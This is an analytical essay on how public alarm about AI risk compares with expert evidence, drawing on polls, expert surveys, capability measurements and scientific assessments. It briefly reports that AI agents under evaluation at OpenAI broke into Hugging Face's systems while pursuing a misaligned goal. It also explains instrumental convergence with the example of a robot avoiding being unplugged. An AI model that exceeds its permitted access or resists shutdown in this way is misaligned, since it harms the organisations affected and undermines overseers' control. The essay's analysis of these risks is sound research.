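# Public alarm, expert evidence and how political elites learn about AI risk

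## What does it mean for alarm to match the evidence?

A large part of the public worries about artificial intelligence (AI), scientists test it for dangers, and governments make policy about it, but these activities move at different speeds. Pollsters ask people how afraid they are, while researchers publish test results and incident reports and argue about what they mean. Legislators, ministers and security officials seldom do any testing themselves, so they have to form a view from whatever information reaches them. The study of public alarm about AI asks how closely people's fears follow the evidence, and how those in power learn about both.

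In a June 2026 poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), a quarter of registered US voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction yet left it off their list of top two issues. The answers measure perceived likelihood and political priority, which are different things. The combination may still seem strange, since someone who expected a flood to take the house would presumably put flood defences near the top of any list. But neither answer shows whether those voters have judged the risk correctly.

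### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write text, produce code and operate a computer, unlike models that only rank search results or play chess. Over 100 experts helped to produce *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments. The report sorts the dangers into three commonly used categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It helps to split malfunctions into accidents and loss of control, because a chatbot that invents a legal case and a system that nobody can switch off frighten people in very different ways.

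**Misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as running scams, faking intimate images, blackmailing victims or breaking into computer networks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and describes the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong and the harm as already substantial. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how much practical obstacles still hold those novices back.

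**Accidents** happen when a system does its job badly without anyone intending harm, for example by making up a fact, writing faulty code or giving misleading advice. The stakes are higher with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, so a person may not step in before the damage is done.

**Loss of control** means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Experts set different thresholds for it. Bengio and colleagues require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the first brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, gives a newer definition in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An episode that people halt after a few days might meet the UN definition but could not meet the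 stricter one.

**Economic and social harm** can occur even when AI systems work as intended, because so many people and firms use them. People may lose their jobs, or rely on AI so much that their own judgement weakens. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. They also cite studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on overall employment, though other research found that employment fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Their evidence predates December 2025.

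### Concern, salience and the people who decide

Concern is how worried people say they are when a survey asks about a named risk. In September 2026, for example, 73% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The pollster raises the subject, and respondents only have to react to it.

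Salience is how much attention a person or government gives an issue compared with other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in that autumn's congressional elections. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first at 84%. Only 6% of Jain's respondents chose AI, but they had to choose two issues, whereas Pew's could call any number very important. The surveys were months apart, but the difference in the questions probably explains much of the gap.

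People may give a problem low priority without having judged it harmless. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, described a survey in which 2,527 registered voters, recruited from an opt-in online panel and by text message, picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Only 13% picked the national debt and government spending, in a year when the federal government ran a $2 trillion deficit, while 46% picked inflation. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied American opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels prices directly, while debt is abstract and people don't think about it day to day. Human extinction is also very remote from daily life, so the quarter of voters in Jain's poll may be behaving normally.

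Public alarm combines concern and salience. The two need separate figures where these exist, because a person can be very frightened of something and still vote based on petrol prices.

Elites here are people with formal power over policy or direct access to it: legislators, ministers, senior officials, military officers and their staff. The group includes an aide who drafts a senator's questions for a hearing, but not a famous professor who only writes newspaper columns.

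Awareness is often what elites have or lack. It means knowing that a risk has been claimed and on what grounds, and it does not require belief. A briefing, which is a meeting or document meant to inform an official, can make officials aware of a risk without persuading them that it is real. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, lays out three rival views of AI. The first is that AI is mostly hype, the second is that it is a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and the third is that it may lead to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans. An official who reads the booklet learns the case for worrying about superintelligence and can still reject it.

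The government agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. It can also differ from what they believe. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears that AI might endanger humans as a hoax, according to *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Asharq Al-Awsat article citing Bloomberg. He had obviously heard the claim, though his remarks don't show how well he knew the grounds for it. At the same time, he announced a new AI force and said he would appoint an AI "czar". So AI was on his agenda even though he did not think the danger was real.

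### Level, ranking and timing

The other half of the comparison is expert evidence: test results, incident reports, scientific assessments and surveys of experts, including the disagreement they record. Saying that alarm "matches" this evidence could mean at least three things, each worth testing separately.

The test of **level** is whether people put a risk higher or lower than experts do. It is the easiest test to get wrong, because both groups have to answer the same question about the same harm over the same period. In Jain's June poll, 27% of voters called extinction "likely". A few months later, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" of it in a Politico poll that Talking Points Memo discussed in *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* A person can consistently think an outcome is a moderate risk and also unlikely, so the two results don't show that fear more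 than doubled over the summer. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned, but that figure can't be compared directly with an expert's forecast, which gives a probability rather than a degree of worry.

**Ranking** is whether the risks that worry experts most are also the ones that worry others most. This test is less fragile because people can rank dangers without attaching a number to any of them. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, read his university's poll as showing that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. That order fits well with the evidence on documented harm, where misuse ranks first. It may fit less well with expert opinion about the worst possible outcomes. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a rare catastrophe can outrank a common nuisance. Anyone who applies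 the ranking test therefore has to say whether the experts' list is ordered by likelihood, severity, the product of the two, or the quality of the evidence.

**Timing** is whether alarm moves when the evidence moves. Measuring it requires asking the same question more than once, ideally of the same people before and after new evidence appears. In the survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 1,241 of the 1,320 US adults interviewed in June and July 2026 had also taken part in February and March. Even with this overlap, a shift of a point or two would be weak evidence that alarm had changed, because the margin of error for a single round is about 3.5 percentage points.

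Repeating a survey question can also reveal changes in concern that the evidence alone does not explain. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had the same test results and incidents to react to. Perhaps they saw different news, or trusted different people to interpret it. A national average would show a moderate rise in concern but hide that nearly all of it came from liberals.

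An example with invented numbers shows how a group can pass one test and fail another. Suppose experts and the residents of two towns each estimate the chances of a crippling cyberattack, a biological attack and a serious loss of control over AI in the next ten years. Researchers then publish worrying new results about loss of control. When everyone answers again, only the estimates for loss of control change.

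| Invented estimates | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control, before | Loss of control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| Town A | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Town B | 9% | 10% | 11% | 22% |

In the first round, Town A fails on level because its estimates are five times the experts' figures for every risk, but it ranks the risks in the same order as the experts. Town B does very well on level, with every estimate within three points of the experts' figure, but it ranks the risks in exactly the reverse order.

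When the new results arrive, the experts double their estimate for loss of control. Town B does the same, so it passes on timing. Town A doesn't change its views, but it now fails on ranking as well, because the experts put loss of control first and Town A still puts it last. Town B now agrees with the experts about the biggest danger. A journalist could accurately call Town A panicky, well informed or complacent, depending on which test they used and when they used it.

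The table leaves out salience. Residents of Town B might hold sensible estimates and still care more about hospital waiting times. There is no expert figure to compare their priorities with, because laboratory tests of a model can't show how far above or below healthcare voters should rank AI. Researchers can still test the timing of salience by checking whether AI moves up voters' lists after a serious incident, but the idea of a "correct" level of salience doesn't make much sense without a prior view about what politics is for.

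### Why a mismatch does not show who is wrong

Town A might be right. Experts' estimates are the best available guide in many fields, but on frontier AI they rest on thin evidence that can quickly become outdated, as a recent case shows. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. They explained that such a scenario would require AI systems that could undermine human control, tended to use that ability harmfully, and operated in a setting that gave them the opportunity.

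Seven months later the UN's scientific panel published its brief on a security breach. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and had chaired the February assessment, said three things had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

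A voter who rated the danger higher than the experts did in February would have failed the test then, but would have looked less mistaken by September. The vindication would be only partial, because people did halt the incident and the UN panel used the looser definition of loss of control. The panel also declined to predict a severe loss of control, though it did not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. Still, some of what looks like public error may just come from comparing the public's views with an old assessment.

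Experts also disagree with each other, so public alarm cannot match all of their views. Some consider human extinction through AI plausible. Others think catastrophic loss of control is implausible, because AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Averaging the two views could produce a number that hardly any expert believes. This disagreement does not make the public a better authority. After reporting the 63% figure, Talking Points Memo sensibly cautioned that majority opinion may be a poor proxy for reality on this issue.

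Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, their alarm could still differ, because people weigh other things too. A patient may accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation she chose, and be furious about a much smaller chance of dying from a chemical plant a company built next door without asking her. She understands the numbers but objects to the lack of consent, and perhaps to the unfairness of carrying a risk while someone else profits. She may also distrust the company's account of its own safety tests. A survey respondent who ticks "very concerned" about AI could have any of these reasons, so her answer can't show that she has misjudged the odds unless the pollster separately asks how likely she thinks the harm is.

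Judging alarm by its timing is open to a similar objection. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. The Federation of American Scientists booklet suggests that policymakers ask anyone proposing a policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether they expect it to arrive in time to act. Someone who expects proof to come too late has a reason to be alarmed before it arrives, but on a chart of concern against published evidence, they would look the same as someone who had panicked.

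We can call a mismatch between alarm and evidence a mistake only if it rests on a factual belief that somebody can check. A minister who believes that no AI agent has ever broken into another company's systems is wrong, whatever he thinks about consent or fairness. If he knows about the breach and judges the remaining risk worth taking, he may still be wrong, but a poll can't show it.

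## What do the experts say, and how far do they agree?

No one can say that a minister or a voter is wrong about the facts of AI without knowing what those facts are. The four kinds of expert evidence differ a good deal in how much they can prove, and none can give a measured probability of catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

### Four kinds of evidence

Capability tests provide the firmest evidence. Researchers set a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and see whether it succeeds. A success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but not that it would attack anyone or that defenders would fail to notice. A failure proves less, because a tester with better tools might have got the same model to succeed.

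Incident reports can show that a kind of failure is possible, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But to estimate how often agents do this, we would also need to know how many ran without doing it, and companies may not notice or report every case. An incident that people contained is also weak evidence about whether they could contain a worse one.

Scientific assessments combine such findings, and the best known is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues. They weigh many studies and record where experts disagree, so one bad paper is less likely to mislead their readers. They judge how strong the evidence is rather than estimate the odds of disaster. These judgements can become outdated quickly, as their February view of loss of control did.

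Assessors can also take a route to disaster and look for a step that would block it. RAND, an American research organisation, did this in 2025, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Its researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They said this could change if militaries built AI into the chain of decisions, or if AI models gained unauthorised access. They thought AI might transform the design of pathogens, but still pictured humans carrying out any attack. This work is useful, but assessors can only rule out routes that somebody has thought of.

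The probabilities come from surveys, which are the weakest of the four as evidence about the future. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, whereas a weather forecaster can be checked against thousands of days of weather. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the best-known survey by the people who run it, concedes that such forecasts are rough but makes two good points in favour of surveys. They disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than those of the official in charge.

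### What AI models could do, 2023 to 2026

To test whether public alarm changes with the evidence, we need dated evidence. The most widely used series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a given model fails half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

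A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, a rate most employers would not accept from staff. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore shows a steep rise from 2023 to early 2026, then becomes almost impossible to interpret just before the incidents of that summer.

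Progress in mathematics was even more abrupt. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected and shortened the test in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the gap.

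*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That is the company's own figure about its product, and writing code is only part of doing research. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up its own development until years of progress took months or less. The paper calls the evidence that this could happen preliminary.

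These numbers show when AI became more capable, and anyone whose worry depended only on capabilities should have become steadily more worried after 2023. They don't measure danger, because a model that can do a day's work on a hospital's network could repair the network or break into it.

### What researchers forecast

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so they had seen very little of the progress described above.

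The most quoted question is about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. A minority of very high answers pulls up the mean. The spread is more informative than either figure. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Someone who expects humans to survive but permanently lose power could also answer 10%, so these answers can't all be read as estimates of extinction.

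Researchers' fears probably didn't double in a year, even though the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The mean in 2023 was already 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People like to answer in round numbers, and if many choose 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Earlier estimates were also fairly stable. The median researcher gave a 5% chance in both 2016 and 2022 to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

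Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive have changed far more. AI Impacts defines this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its surveys ask when there will be a 50% chance of it. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The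 institute set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The more recent survey gives the later date, even though its panellists had seen much more capable models. The two surveys differ in their definitions and their respondents, so we can't tell how much of the gap is real disagreement. The panellists also disagree a lot among themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%.

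The panel has focused more on AI's progress and effects than on disaster. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, an institute researcher explained that the institute usually studied risk in separate projects, with respondents who knew the particular danger well. In late spring 2026 the institute did ask about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, drew on the institute's surveys and concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds were still worrying.

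Three smaller surveys are more recent than AI Impacts' data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews polled AI researchers in October 2026. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned researchers and experts across the Nordic countries, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

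| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%; middle half from 1% to 25% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 international experts | A catastrophe by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
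| Cybernews, in Alliancy, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over four in ten gave at least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, in Omni | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some thought nobody knew enough to estimate |

The 10% figure appears in three of the four rows but refers to very different events. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. An expert could think a catastrophe of that size quite likely by 2030 and still regard extinction as absurd.

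### How much the question matters

AI Impacts has an even stranger example of how wording affects answers. It asked when machines could do every task, and also when they could fully automate every occupation. The two questions sound almost the same. A nurse's job is a bundle of tasks, and if machines could do each of them better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would be left for the nurse. Yet the surveyed researchers' date for occupations was 2098, 56 years after their date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of replacing a person.

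The date of 2042 is calculated from researchers' survey answers, not given by them directly. Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

The answers on extinction varied less when AI Impacts changed the wording. In 2023 it randomly assigned researchers one of three versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Some critics object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing and described a worry that speculative scenarios distract people from harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. That is a fair complaint about priorities,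 but it doesn't show that the researchers misreported their beliefs.

I would worry more that the short questions leave out what governments will do. In the Delphi study, the number of risks that experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when they assumed some practical precautions. A commenter on Hanania's article noted that some optimistic forecasters may be expecting governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, citing their optimism as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

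### Who answers

AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, down from 15% in the previous round. About 760 respondents, or 4% of those invited, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. We don't know what those who didn't reply think, and if worried researchers were much more likely to reply, the survey's median estimate would be too high.

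AI Impacts argues from its 2023 data that this is unlikely. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They would have had no special reason to use the survey to campaign.

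This rules out the theory that a crowd of activists produced the result, but not a milder bias, since people who find all talk of future AI silly may have deleted the email. There may also be bias in the other direction, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher estimates of the risk when they did.

The sample probably includes too few employees of frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several very high estimates that current and former employees have given in public. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly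 said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These people know the systems well, but they are not a representative sample. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly shares the alarm. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it used its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

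### Why experts disagree

One possible explanation is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments about catastrophic risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey of 111 people. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

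Field asked them to rate their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. A robot told to water the plants can't do it if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to avoid being unplugged, and so does a robot told to do almost anything else. Some 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Just 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

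The experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

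But the causation could easily run the other way, with people who already worry about AI choosing to read about it. The pattern Field found is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A handful of safety researchers, who chose their careers because of these risks and learned the vocabulary at work, might account for much of this correlation. Repeating the analysis without them would be an easy check.

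There is some evidence that worried people seek the subject out. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The audience wasn't a sample of AI researchers and answered a slightly different question from AI Impacts', but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two groups' estimates.

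Field also ran an experiment that bears on his theory. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, including a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a neutral article from WIRED. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, the warnings should have made people more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, and the readings took only a few minutes, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. A better test would give a random group of sceptical researchers a proper course and question them again months later.

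I suspect unfamiliarity explains some of the disagreement and self-selection rather more. Neither explains all of it, because well-informed people disagree too. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero, and both have argued about the subject for years. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided on whether AI could improve itself explosively.

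Field found that experts' opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people control or as an agent that they might not be able to control. Someone who sees AI as a tool will interpret better results on a capability test as evidence of a better tool, so new test results alone may not bring the two groups closer to agreement.

### Where experts agree

Experts agree most about harms that don't require AI to go rogue. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. Similarly, 38% of researchers in the Cybernews poll named malicious use as the main danger of the next decade, more than chose any other danger. In a separate survey of over 4,000 AI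 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question, though the survey's response rate was just 4%.

Most experts also think catastrophic risk deserves serious work. In Field's sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about it, including many who thought people overstate the danger. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

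Experts disagree about how fast AI should be developed. When AI Impacts asked which global pace would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Opinion may have shifted by October 2026, when nearly 40% of Cybernews' respondents wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. But that poll was small, took place during a very public row about AI safety, and may have attracted people with strong views.

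Experts disagree widely about the probability of disaster. A voter who puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 2% and one who puts it at 20% are both within the middle half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Those two voters might want very different policies, though both their estimates are consistent with expert opinion. Far fewer experts would agree with someone who is certain that it will happen, or certain that it won't.

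## How worried is the public, and does its worry follow the evidence?

AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and the public's answers seem even more scattered. In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who took a threat to humanity from AI seriously ranged from 27% to 73%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions, so comparing the public with the experts requires looking at the questions first.

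### What the polls asked

The lowest figure comes from Jain's poll, which asked whether AI was likely to cause human extinction. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether extinction was a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. YouGov (2026) asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. Reuters/Ipsos asked voters whether AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026). Politico's poll, which the London firm Public First ran online, offered several degrees of risk, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's question was the easiest to agree with, since it asked about concern that future AI could "potentially" threaten human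 survival.

| Poll | Respondents | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | US adults | Extinction is a high risk | 33% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA, October 2026 | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
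| Politico, in Blaze Media, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

One person could give answers on both sides of this table without contradicting herself. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the median researcher's answer to AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. She would tell Jain that extinction was unlikely and Quinnipiac that she was concerned. She would also agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement that AI could get out of control. Whether she called 10% a "high risk" would probably depend on whether she compared it with the chance of losing a card game or the chance of a plane crashing.

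How worried the public looks in a poll depends on which answers the person reporting it counts as worry. In Politico's poll, 17% of adults were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (2026), from the Russian news agency Interfax, reports that another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% didn't answer. A headline writer could therefore accurately say that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans think AI might destroy humanity.

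The word "concerned" is especially ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that YouGov's question mixes up how likely people think the outcome is with how bad it would be. Parents can be very concerned about a child drowning while knowing it almost certainly won't happen.

AI looks much less frightening when people compare it with other threats. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. That August, the firm asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, only 9% to 16% in each country picked robots or AI, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. In the American results, climate change and pandemics came next after nuclear war (YouGov, 2025). These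 findings are compatible, since someone can worry about AI and still think three other threats are more likely to cause extinction.

Other answers are harder to reconcile. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% of Americans were concerned early in 2026 that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks or months later, 45% said the same of AI. The gap is within the margin of error, but the first figure should be clearly higher, because "a technology" covers both AI and other threats such as nuclear weapons.

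Polls on whether AI will surpass human intelligence appear to conflict. In a Yahoo/YouGov survey in October 2025, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 2025). Five months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Opinion may have shifted that much over the winter, but more likely many people had no firm view and agreed with whichever prospect the pollster described.

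### Level: the public and the experts

Two published studies put the same questions to the public and to experts, though both predate the incidents of 2026. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 scenarios, ranging from lost privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the scenarios as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They also rated existential risks, the group that includes civilisational collapse, as more likely.

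The authors suggest that voters may have overreacted to emotive subjects such as terrorism, or that experts may have played down dangers they were helping to create, but they conclude that they can't tell which from their data. The expert sample is also weak. The authors emailed 8,000 people who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5% took part, so a small group of unusually relaxed or worried respondents could have shifted the result. The Transformative Futures Institute, a non-profit to which several of the authors belong, paid for the study.

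Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 short scenarios from a pool of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public, but they also thought the scenarios were more likely to happen, which seems to contradict the first study.

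The two studies probably got different results because they used different scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described only harms, while Brauner and colleagues also included welcome developments and new abilities. Experts who expect AI to bring large changes, mostly for the better, would produce both results.

Brauner and colleagues also compared the weight that experts and the public gave to risks and benefits when judging a scenario overall. Experts gave risks relatively less weight, so the two groups could have agreed on every risk and still disagreed about whether a development was good. They held similar views of AI in medical diagnosis and in crime, but differed more on AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions, where a person might object to giving a machine authority however accurate it was. Part of the gap therefore looks like a difference in values, which test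 results could not resolve.

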